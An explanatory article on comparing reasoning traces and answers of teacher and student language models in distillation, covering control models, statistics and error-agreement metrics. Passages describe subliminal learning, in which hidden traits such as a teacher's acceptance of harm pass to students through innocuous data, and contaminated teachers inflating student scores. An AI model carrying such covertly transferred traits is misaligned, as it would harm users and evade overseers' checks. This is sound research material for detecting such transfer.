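# Comparing the reasoning transcripts and final answers of teacher and student language models: methods and pitfalls

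## What is compared, and what is the comparison meant to find out?

Knowledge distillation is a method of training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, developers usually give the teacher a large set of questions, collect the solutions it writes, and train the student to produce similar ones. Then they give both models new questions and compare the transcripts, which is a direct way to find out what the student learned from the teacher.

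Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. At the time, engineers often got their best results by averaging the predictions of many networks, which took too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Building on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators, Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to copy the predictions of a large one. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after training to match the large network's predictions.

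Saving computation is still a common reason to distil. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe others, such as merging several specialist models into one, or teaching a model behaviour that it could at first produce only when given extra information. In the last case, the teacher can be a copy of the student that is given a worked solution.

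### Three forms of distillation

Developers distil language models in three common ways. The choice affects any later comparison because it determines which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student could have learned to match.

The simplest form of distillation is fine-tuning (further training of a model that already works) on text that the teacher wrote. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the standard method. The teacher writes out its reasoning and an answer for every training question, and the developers discard each solution whose final answer is wrong. Training then makes the remaining solutions more probable under the student, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising the sum of −log P(reasoning, answer | question) over those solutions. The filter checks only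 the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step can stay in the training set. Kajitsuka and colleagues note that this form dominates in the distillation of reasoning because it needs only text. It can be used even when a company does not reveal its model's internal probabilities, which is often the case, or when the teacher and student come from model families that cut text into different tokens.

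Where those probabilities are available, the student can learn to match them directly. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers carry more information than the one token it ends up writing. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate this with a picture of a cat. The label is just "cat", but a teacher might give cat 0.72, fox 0.20, dog 0.06 and rabbit 0.02, from which the student can learn that this cat looks rather like a fox. Training shrinks the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities T and the student's probabilities S:

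D(T‖S) = Σ T(a) · log( T(a) / S(a) )

The sum runs over all the options a and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a student swaps the teacher's probabilities for "fox" and "rabbit". Its top choice is still "cat", so comparing answers alone would show no difference from the teacher, but the divergence is about 0.41 (using natural logarithms).

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on solutions it writes itself, which the teacher scores token by token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents one version, developed to address a mismatch in the other two forms. A student trained on fixed text practises continuing someone else's words, but in use it has to continue its own, including its mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a result from the study of imitation learning that, in the worst case, the effect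 of small copying errors grows with the square of the task's length, which is a real concern for models that reason over thousands of tokens. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic problems, on-policy training improved the student 1.9 times as much as the older methods did, on average across student sizes.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, compares training on the teacher's text to watching a chess grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of the novice's own moves. The post also includes a graded transcript in which the student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, although the correct answer is zero because they melt. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of thought but not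 the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from everything before it.

The direction of the divergence also affects what a comparison will find. Thinking Machines uses the reverse form, D(S‖T), which penalises the student for output to which the teacher assigns low probability, but penalises it little for leaving out other things the teacher might write. A student trained this way may settle on one of the teacher's several methods. If the teacher uses a different one during the test, the comparison will understate how similar the two models are.

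On-policy distillation is now part of how large models are made. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using on-policy distillation to replace a stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

### The trace, the answer and the models

A trace is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Some models mark the boundary between the two. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a template that puts the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the answer inside another, so a researcher can separate them automatically. Training for R1-Zero, the first model in that report, rewarded correct answers and proper use of the tags but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. A teacher's answers and traces can therefore differ considerably in reliability before any student is involved.

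The base student is the student model before it trains on the teacher's outputs, and the distilled student is the same model afterwards. A base student here may already be a capable assistant, as it was in Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiments, whereas the field often uses "base" for a model trained only to predict text.

A typical study involves three models: the base student, the distilled student and the teacher. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a much larger DeepSeek model's solutions to medical exam questions. They then examined reasoning traces from all three models.

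### Matching answers, different reasoning

An invented example shows why the trace and the answer need separate comparisons. A pump adds 10 litres of water a minute to an empty 96-litre tank, and a leak drains 2 litres a minute. How long does the tank take to fill? The teacher subtracts the leak from the pump to get 8 litres a minute, divides 96 by 8, and answers 12 minutes. One student writes:

> Without the leak, the tank takes about 10 minutes. In 10 minutes the leak drains 20 litres. Pumping 20 litres back takes 2 more minutes. 10 + 2 = 12. Answer: 12 minutes.

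This student agrees with the teacher and is correct, but its method is different and also faulty. It rounds 9.6 minutes up to 10, and it forgets that the leak keeps running during the last two minutes. The two errors happen to cancel. With a slightly different tank they would not. Another student writes:

> The tank gains 10 − 2 = 8 litres each minute. 96 ÷ 8 = 14. Answer: 14 minutes.

The second student follows the teacher's reasoning step for step but makes a division error and gets the wrong answer. A score based on final answers ranks the first student higher, but someone who wanted to know which student had learned the teacher's method would choose the second.

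Real transcripts can also reach the same correct answer through reasoning that differs in accuracy. On one medical question in Jiang and colleagues' study, the base student and the distilled student both chose the correct option and wrote a step explaining why another option was wrong. The base student's step was accurate, but the distilled student's step confused an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. Two clinical experts and a judge model (a language model that labels other models' outputs) all flagged the error.

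### Accuracy, fidelity and cause

A comparison of student and teacher can be after three different things, and studies sometimes slide from one to another.

*Is the student accurate?* Answering this requires an answer key but not, strictly speaking, a teacher. It also requires testing the base student, because distillation can reduce accuracy. Kajitsuka and colleagues added base students to an earlier experimental design on mathematics problems and found that most of the distilled students scored lower than they had before distillation.

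A comparison can measure fidelity, which is how closely the student reproduces the teacher's behaviour, including its mistakes. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) shows that fidelity differs from accuracy in image classifiers. When the student had the same architecture as its teacher, adding synthetic images to the training set made it agree with the teacher more often but lowered its accuracy. The student had been outperforming its teacher, which is possible only by disagreeing with it. When the teacher was instead a combination of three networks, and considerably better than the student, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

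Later results on how fidelity relates to accuracy are also mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that when training data is scarce, students with higher fidelity gain more from distillation, though none matches the teacher perfectly. For language models, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, measured similarity of answers and similarity of reasoning separately. On one set of arithmetic problems, small students gave the same answer as a larger teacher up to 94.5% of the time, but the students that agreed with the teacher more tended to perform worse (a rank correlation of −0.63). On most of the other arithmetic benchmarks, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Similarity of reasoning did not predict performance either. It seems safest to measure accuracy and fidelity separately.

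*Did the teacher cause the resemblance?* This is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because models can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to distillation. One reason is that both are accurate. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models that score 55%, 75% and 95% on a test. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of the questions, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, because both are right at least that often. The higher agreement is therefore not evidence that the middle model learned from the strongest. Another reason is shared ancestry. Agarwal and colleagues' teacher and students came from one model family and had the same pretraining data, so they were probably already quite similar before distillation.

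Separating the teacher's influence from these other sources requires comparing more models than the teacher and the distilled student. The base student shows how similar the student was to the teacher before distillation, and a control student, trained the same way but from a different source, shows how much similarity any such training would have produced. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) test whether a distilled student still follows its teacher on unfamiliar questions or returns to its behavior from before distillation. For each sentence the student writes, they compare the probabilities that the teacher, the base student and the distilled student assign to it. They conclude that sentences characteristic of the teacher do appear in the student's answers to new questions.

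### Who makes these comparisons

Developers mostly want to know whether a cheaper model can stand in for an expensive one. Accuracy is the natural place to start, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its smaller distilled models outperformed the original versions of the same models. But accuracy may not be enough for deployment, because, as Stanton and colleagues point out, developers often want the student to keep other properties of the large model, such as confidence levels that match how often it is right, or robustness to unusual inputs. If the student behaves differently from the teacher, tests of the teacher are weak evidence about the student. Developers who merge several specialists into one model have another reason to compare them with the student. Song and Zheng note that good specialists do not automatically produce a student that keeps all their strengths.

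Researchers who study distillation itself are more interested in what it transfers. Thinking Machines repeats a long-standing worry that a student can pick up its teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Researchers also cannot tell from scores alone whether a student has learned to reason as its teacher does or has become better at using what it already knew.

A doctor may read a trace to decide whether to trust a suggested diagnosis, a safety team may monitor traces for signs of unsafe behaviour, and a developer may use them to train another model. Jiang and colleagues argue that these uses require checking the trace itself. Their argument does not depend on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually determined the answer. A false claim about how the kidney works can mislead a doctor even if it played no part in the model's choice of answer.

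## Which models and questions does a fair comparison need?

Suppose a teacher and its distilled student give the same final answer to 78% of the questions on a test. That number alone is no evidence that the student learned anything from the teacher, because accuracy and shared ancestry can produce agreement too. To separate these causes, researchers measure other students against the same teacher. Here are invented results for four versions of one student model:

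| Student | Further training | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Base student | None | 66% |
| Control student | Textbook solutions | 72% |
| Control student | Another teacher's solutions | 75% |
| Distilled student | This teacher's solutions | 78% |

The distilled student gained 12 points over the base student, but only 3 of those points are specific to this teacher, because the student that learned from another teacher gained 9. The student that trained on textbook solutions gained 6, which suggests that about half of the 12 points came from practice on this kind of question. A study that tested only the base student and the distilled student would probably credit all 12 points to the teacher.

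### The base student

Even models from different families can be similar before distillation. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) ranked the sentences in 128 reasoning traces by their importance to a DeepSeek teacher and to a Llama student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 before distillation and 0.78 after, so the second figure alone would overstate how much of the teacher's way of reasoning the student had picked up. The experiment had no control student, so the increase of 0.08 could come from this teacher or from training on worked solutions of any kind.

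The base student should be the exact checkpoint (saved version of the model) from which distillation started. Many companies release both a raw checkpoint, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned one, trained further to answer requests. Researchers who can start from either face a trade-off.

A raw checkpoint may keep generating text after its answer, or never put the answer where the grading program checks for it. The program counts these failures as disagreements with the teacher. Distillation tends to fix them quickly, so the student can seem to move towards the teacher when it has mostly learned a format. A control student helps because it learns the format too. Another solution is to use a measurement that doesn't depend on format. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, recorded the probability that each raw model gave to a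 particular next word, without asking it to hold a conversation.

An instruction-tuned checkpoint avoids the format problem, but its earlier training may already have included distillation. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, two widely used open model families, used distillation to improve their smaller models. If the earlier teacher resembled the new one, the base student starts out similar to the new teacher, which leaves less change to detect.

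The base student's behavior before training also determines which changes a study can detect. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the base student, a Qwen3-8B model, backtracked (dropped a line of reasoning and tried again) 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The solutions it trained on, written by a model called Kimi K3, backtracked 0.23 times, and the distilled student backtracked 0.27 times. The change is clear because the base student's rate was so much higher than that of the training solutions. A base student that seldom backtracked could have ended up at the same rate, and the comparison could not have shown whether the teacher had any influence. Even here, the student matched the training text, which may not reflect how Kimi K3 usually reasons, because the researchers had shown it the correct product of each reaction and asked for a concise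 trace.

The evidence on which checkpoint to prefer is indirect. A sensible default is the one developers would use in practice. If the budget allows, researchers can run the whole experiment from both checkpoints, with a control student for each, and check whether the difference between teachers appears in both cases.

### A control student from another teacher

The idea of a control student with a different teacher comes from Stanton and colleagues, whose example of three unrelated models showed how accuracy alone produces agreement. Their remedy was to train a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, then measure how often each student agrees with the first teacher. If the two rates are similar, the first student agrees with its teacher mainly because both are accurate. Comparing accuracies cannot replace this check, because in their image-classification experiments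 fidelity to the teacher sometimes rose while accuracy fell.

With language models, a fair comparison also requires training the students on the same questions. If researchers discard wrong solutions separately for each teacher, the weaker teacher's student gets fewer questions, and probably easier ones. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once.

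Tang and Yen used three versions of one Qwen model as teachers: the original, one trained to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its task, and one trained to avoid such risks. All three wrote solutions to ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions, mostly in science. Tang and Yen trained three smaller models on those solutions, one from an earlier generation of the Qwen family and two from other families. They then gave these students workplace scenarios in which the more effective option carried a risk of harm. The Qwen student avoided the harmful option 31% of the time after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 46% with the original and 59% with the harm-avoiding one. All three versions of this student scored between 54% and 58% on held-out science questions, so a comparison of accuracy would have missed the difference. A student from another family, Granite, showed the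 same order, at 28%, 45% and 52%. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

Using versions of one model as teachers isolates a single property. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) extends this approach with teachers at six values of one setting. At one extreme, the teacher solves every training problem with a short answer. Because all the teachers solve the same 4,000 mathematics problems, differences between the students should come from the style of the solutions.

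The drawback is that a control teacher that shares most of the first teacher's habits will pass them on to the control student, so subtracting the control student's agreement removes part of the influence the researchers wanted to measure. In the invented example, the 3 points measure only what the first teacher passed on beyond what the control teacher would have. A control teacher from another company would share fewer habits with the first teacher, but it would also differ from it in many ways at once.

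It may also be a worse match for the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports results for many teacher-student pairings. Stronger teachers did not reliably produce better students, and teachers from distant model families often did worse. Students of two equally accurate teachers can therefore differ considerably in accuracy. The less accurate student will usually agree less with an accurate teacher for that reason alone, so researchers should report every student's accuracy. They can also correct for these differences with chance-corrected agreement, which measures agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies alone would produce.

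Sometimes the control shows that a student's gain depends on the choice of teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distilled several teachers into the same small Qwen model, using the same recipe, random seeds and data split. It measured the quality of the students' summaries rather than their resemblance to the teacher, but the same logic applies. The student of a teacher trained to reason scored 18.7 points above the base student, while the student of an ordinary teacher of the same size scored only 0.6 points above it, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

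### Control students without a teacher

A control student can also learn from reference answers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* compares pairs of students with the same architecture and training settings, one trained on the teacher's probabilities and the other on the correct labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the label-trained student reached 35% accuracy with a tenth of the training images, and the distilled student scored 25 points higher. With all the images, the advantage was 2 points. The teacher's probabilities clearly helped more than the labels alone, but how much more depended on how many labels the student had.

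For reasoning models, a student trained only on final answers, such as "12 minutes", would be a poor control. It would get no practice writing a trace, so it would differ from the distilled student in output length and format as well as in its teacher. Solutions written by people would make a better control, though their style also differs from any model's.

A more radical control removes the information from the teacher's signal and keeps the rest of the training. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, call this random control distillation. Their ordinary students minimise a weighted sum of two terms:

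(1 − α) · (error on the correct label) + α · D(T‖S)

D(T‖S) is the KL divergence between teacher and student, and α sets how much the teacher counts. In the random control, T gives each of the K options probability 1/K, so the student still learns to be less certain but learns nothing about the teacher's predictions. Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained independent models from the teacher's starting weights, with the data in a different order. They counted a result as transfer only if the distilled students were significantly closer to the teacher than both kinds of control on most similarity measures.

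With this design, some apparent successes of distillation don't need a teacher. On photographs of house numbers, the random controls reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 95.4% for the best distilled students and 95.2% for independent training. The teacher's information helped on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, where the best distilled students reached 70.3% and the best random controls 68.4%. It also helped slightly with a small language model trained on Shakespeare. That model disagreed with its teacher's top prediction 18% of the time, compared with about 24% for both kinds of control, and much of the extra agreement was on the teacher's mistakes.

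Mason-Williams and colleagues show that their random control is mathematically equivalent to label smoothing, an older technique that spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong labels. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, label smoothing added only 0.4 points to accuracy with a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, while distillation added 25. The two studies used different data and settings, so they don't establish a general rule, but they are consistent with the view that softer targets can account for much of distillation's benefit when labels are plentiful and very little of it when labels are scarce.

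Random targets can also make the control student much less accurate. With α at 0.9, one set of random controls fell to 40% accuracy, while the distilled students reached 64%. Almost any competent student will agree with the teacher more than such a weak control does. Random targets also have no obvious equivalent for written solutions, since random words would teach a student to write nonsense. One substitute could be to train the control student on its own correct solutions, which gives it practice without outside influence.

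### Shared ancestry

Models that start from the same weights can agree closely even without distillation. In one of Mason-Williams and colleagues' image experiments, the teacher and a model trained from the same starting weights without distillation were each right about 60% of the time, yet they gave the same answer on 84.7% of the images. Distillation raised this to 84.9%. When the student was a smaller network with a different architecture, a network of that design trained without distillation agreed with the teacher on only 50% of the images.

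Language models from one family often share an architecture and much of their pretraining data, and sometimes their starting weights. Models from competing companies were also trained on much of the same public text. Comparing the teacher with the base student reveals most of this existing similarity. However, published information about how models are related can be wrong. Tang and colleagues wanted to use a published set of small language models that were supposed to have different starting weights, but found that the weights were the same and had to train replacements.

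Shared ancestry can also make distillation itself more powerful. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction about cats, on about 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before training.

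Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the shared starting point. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, under certain conditions any training step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. The student can then pick up unrelated behaviour from the teacher. In their experiments, the effect did not transfer between models with independent starting weights.

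Later work found that a teacher's preference can sometimes pass to a student without shared ancestry, but the effect is much weaker. Tang and colleagues compared students of teachers that favoured a particular animal with control students trained on numbers from an unaltered model. When teacher and student were the same small model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% of the students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. In on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text, pairs with the same ancestry had no consistent advantage.

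Studies disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, and in 13% when the test used none. The model's normal rate was 9%. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a small model, but some of their strongest results between different models came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

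Even when the effect occurs, it is not always clear what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that if every teacher in an experiment loves owls, the student may have learned to like owls or merely to mention them. A control teacher that dislikes owls could show which it learned.

Tang and Yen's students acquired attitudes to risk from correct solutions to ordinary questions, a less artificial setting than the experiments with cats and numbers. In some cases, the teacher that wrote the solutions came from another model family. Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens at which the two altered teachers would have written different tokens. Excluding those tokens from training shrank the gap between the students by 28% for one student model and 64% for another, compared with excluding the same number of random tokens. Having another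 model paraphrase the solutions did not remove the gap.

Researchers cannot rule out the transfer of a trait by reading the training data. If the teacher shares its starting model with the student and the control teacher does not, a difference between the students trained on each teacher's outputs may come from the shared starting model and not from anything distinctive about the teacher. Ideally, both teachers are equally related to the student. Researchers should also train both students by the same method and test them with and without the system prompt used in training.

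### Test questions that no model has seen

Test questions can leak into a comparison in several places, and control students do not always correct for it.

If a test question is in the distillation set, the student may have memorized the teacher's solution. It will then repeat the teacher's answer, perhaps in the teacher's words, without having learned anything that applies to new questions. A control student trained on a different teacher's solutions makes this worse, because it repeats that teacher's solution instead, and the difference between the two students looks like evidence that the first teacher's method transferred.

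Test questions can also leak into pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the pretraining data of the Qwen2.5 models probably included common mathematics benchmarks such as MATH-500. A Qwen teacher and a Qwen student might then agree because both memorized the answer. The base student and the control student had the same pretraining, so their agreement with the teacher will be inflated in the same way, and subtracting it removes most of the inflation. But questions that every model has memorized cannot reveal a difference between students. The paper addresses this with a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which cannot have been in any model's training data.

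A teacher that has trained on the test can also pass the benefit to its student. *Training on the Test Model* (2024) distilled models that rank search results and found that contaminated teachers produced students that scored higher, even when leaked test data made up less than 0.1% of the training examples. Mansurov and colleagues tested whether this could happen through unrelated text. They trained a teacher on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a small student on the lists. The student's score rose from 26.3% to 29.8%.

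The control gives reason to be cautious about that result. A student trained on numbers from a clean teacher reached 28.3%, so only 1.5 points are specific to the contaminated teacher. The test has 198 questions, so the difference is three questions, and the model started close to the 25% it would get by guessing. When the teachers wrote ordinary prose instead of numbers, the difference was 5 points, or ten questions. That is more persuasive, but most of these results come from a single training run.

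Searching for exact copies of test questions is not enough to prevent leaks, because it misses paraphrases. *Data Laundering* (2024) measured how similar the questions in two training sets were to those in GPQA. The average similarity was not very informative, but 47 pairs of questions from a medical training set and GPQA passed a threshold for close similarity, compared with 2 pairs for a reading-comprehension set. It therefore makes sense to inspect the closest matches.

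Tang and Yen used 1,131 held-out questions from the science subjects covered in training and 5,753 from subjects that training did not cover. With both sets, researchers can see whether a resemblance extends beyond the material the student trained on.

### How many questions, and how many students

An extra 3 points of agreement could be due to chance if the test has too few questions. Suppose the invented test has 500 questions, and the distilled student agrees with the teacher on 390 of them while the control student agrees on 375. Treating these as two separate percentages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −2.3 to 8.3 points for the difference.

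That method ignores the fact that both students answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each question first. Score a question +1 if only the distilled student agrees with the teacher, −1 if only the control student does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is still 3 points, and its standard error is

√(variance of the question scores / number of questions)

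If 45 questions score +1 and 30 score −1, the interval narrows to about −0.4 to 6.4 points. Pairing narrows it because the students mostly match the teacher, or fail to, on the same questions, and those questions no longer add noise. The interval still includes zero, so a fair conclusion would be that the test was too small. With 2,000 questions and the same proportions, the interval would be about 1.3 to 4.7 points.

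In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. When two models have accuracies near 50%, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison and about 8 for a paired one. Averaging many answers to each problem removes variation between sampling runs and lowers the smallest detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points.

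The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. The researcher draws 500 questions at random from the 500 on the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the students. After perhaps 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. As *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) specifies, each round must use the same draw of questions for every model, or the benefit of pairing is lost. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. It is more useful for measures with no convenient formula for the standard error.

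Both methods give unreliable results if they treat related answers as independent. Five answers to the same question, or to five questions about the same passage, provide less evidence than answers to five unrelated questions. The documentation of *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, recommends resampling whole groups, so that all the answers to a question stay together. For one reading test, Miller found that accounting for shared passages made the standard error three times as large. A study that compares many pairs of models also needs a stricter significance threshold for each pair, because some differences will look significant by chance. *evalci* applies such a correction across all pairs.

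None of these intervals covers the variation from retraining the students. A new random seed gives a slightly different student, and a new batch of solutions from the same teacher may change the student more. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the seed for generating the teacher's data had much more effect than the seed for training. Researchers therefore need several distilled students and several control students, preferably with fresh solutions for each. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ten students for each teacher and setting. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* used only three pairs, but the reasoning teacher's student led by 19.1, 17.5 and 17.9 points, so a fourth pair would be unlikely to reverse the result.

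## Do student and teacher give the same answers and make the same mistakes?

Accuracy limits how often a teacher and its student can agree, as Stanton and colleagues' example of three unrelated models showed. Suppose a teacher gets 90 of 100 questions right and its student gets 70 right. The student can be right on at most 10 questions that the teacher gets wrong, so both models are right on at least 60. The teacher also gets at least 20 questions right that the student gets wrong, so they can agree on at most 80. An agreement of 60% is therefore the lowest possible for these two models, though it might look respectable in a table of results.

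### Agreement beyond what accuracy produces

The same limits apply if researchers record only whether each model was right or wrong and count the questions on which the two match. If the models' errors were independent, the expected share of matches would be

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

The first term is the chance that both are right and the second is the chance that both are wrong. If the observed share is 0.74, the excess is 0.08 out of a possible 0.34:

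(0.74 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.24

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann call this quantity error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between human raters, to compare image classifiers with people. A value of 0 means the two models match as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means they always match.

In this example, a value of 0.24 means that the student fails on 7 of the 10 questions the teacher gets wrong. The student fails on 30% of questions overall, so independence predicts only 3 shared failures. Geirhos and colleagues simulate independent models to find out how large such an overlap could be by chance. Here, if the models were independent, 7 or more shared failures would occur in fewer than 1 test in 100.

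Error consistency between these two models can be at most 0.41, because they can match on at most 80 questions. For a student that scores 85%, the maximum would be 0.77. Error consistency removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but accuracy still limits how high it can go, so it helps to report each student's maximum alongside the result.

Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, even when the classifiers had different architectures. On two of three kinds of altered image, the consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero. The classifiers made similar errors without learning from one another.

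Matching errors do not establish that two models use the same method. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, sorting algorithms that work differently but always produce the same output. They regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### CAPA

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer a model gives, so a student that failed on exactly the same questions as its teacher would score 1 even if its wrong answers were always different from the teacher's. It also ignores confidence, treating a model that is 51% sure of an option the same as one that is 99% sure. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to address both problems.

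For a test with N multiple-choice questions, let T(o) and S(o) be the probabilities that teacher and student give to option o. The observed agreement is

observed = (1/N) · Σ over questions of Σ over options of T(o) · S(o)

This is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. The agreement expected from independent models is

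expected = t · s + (1 − t)(1 − s) · (1/N) · Σ over questions of 1/(K − 1)

Here t and s are the average probabilities that teacher and student give to the correct option, and K is the number of options in a question. The second term assumes that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the K − 1 wrong options. The last step is the same as before:

CAPA = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

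Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two models that answer two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose the first option each time, which is right for the first question and wrong for the second, so their error consistency is 1. The observed agreement in CAPA is 0.61 and the expected agreement is about 0.505, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

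Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can rise when a student becomes more confident, even if the student's probabilities move away from the teacher's. If the less confident model in the example above were the teacher, an exact copy of it would score only 0.09, because two unsure models often pick different options, while the more confident model would score 0.21. Goel and colleagues offer a version of CAPA for cases where probabilities are unavailable, which gives the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0, and calculating it as well helps to detect this problem. KL divergence also helps, since it is zero for an exact copy, but it does not correct for accuracy.

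Goel and colleagues also used CAPA to compare 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They left out pairs from the same developer so that distillation and continued training of one model would not distort the result. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The reason is unclear, though a preliminary analysis suggested that question difficulty explained little of the trend.

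This makes a rise in CAPA after distillation harder to interpret. If training makes the student more capable, its mistakes may become more like those of strong models in general, including models it never learned from. The most useful control student is therefore about as accurate as the distilled student.

### Shared wrong answers

A shared wrong answer is stronger evidence of a connection than a shared correct one, because a question usually has many possible wrong answers. If wrong answers were random, two models that both missed a ten-option question would choose the same wrong option one time in nine.

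Even unrelated models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs agreed more often when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture or were more accurate.

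A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Agreement this high is a good reason to suspect a connection, but we can't tell from it whether the cause is distillation or a shared base model.

Some shared errors come from the questions themselves. On a test of legal knowledge in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because that option was attractive. The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and the key marked it wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare in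 a test of over 12,000 questions, but a study of shared errors will collect them, so it is worth checking the key for every question that all the models miss in the same way.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measure shared errors in a way that allows for attractive wrong answers. They pair each answer from one model with each answer from the other to the same question and calculate

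wrong-answer agreement = (pairs with the same wrong answer) / (pairs with at least one wrong answer)

In the example with 100 questions, at least one model is wrong on 33. If the two models give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 7 questions they both miss, the wrong-answer agreement is 5/33, or about 15%. This equals the share of the 33 questions that both models miss (7/33) multiplied by the share of those 7 on which they give the same wrong answer (5/7). Researchers can also report the two shares separately.

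To estimate how much of this would happen by chance, Tieman and Markou look at the other models in their study. If e and f are the error rates of the two models, then

expected = h · e · f / (e + f − e · f)

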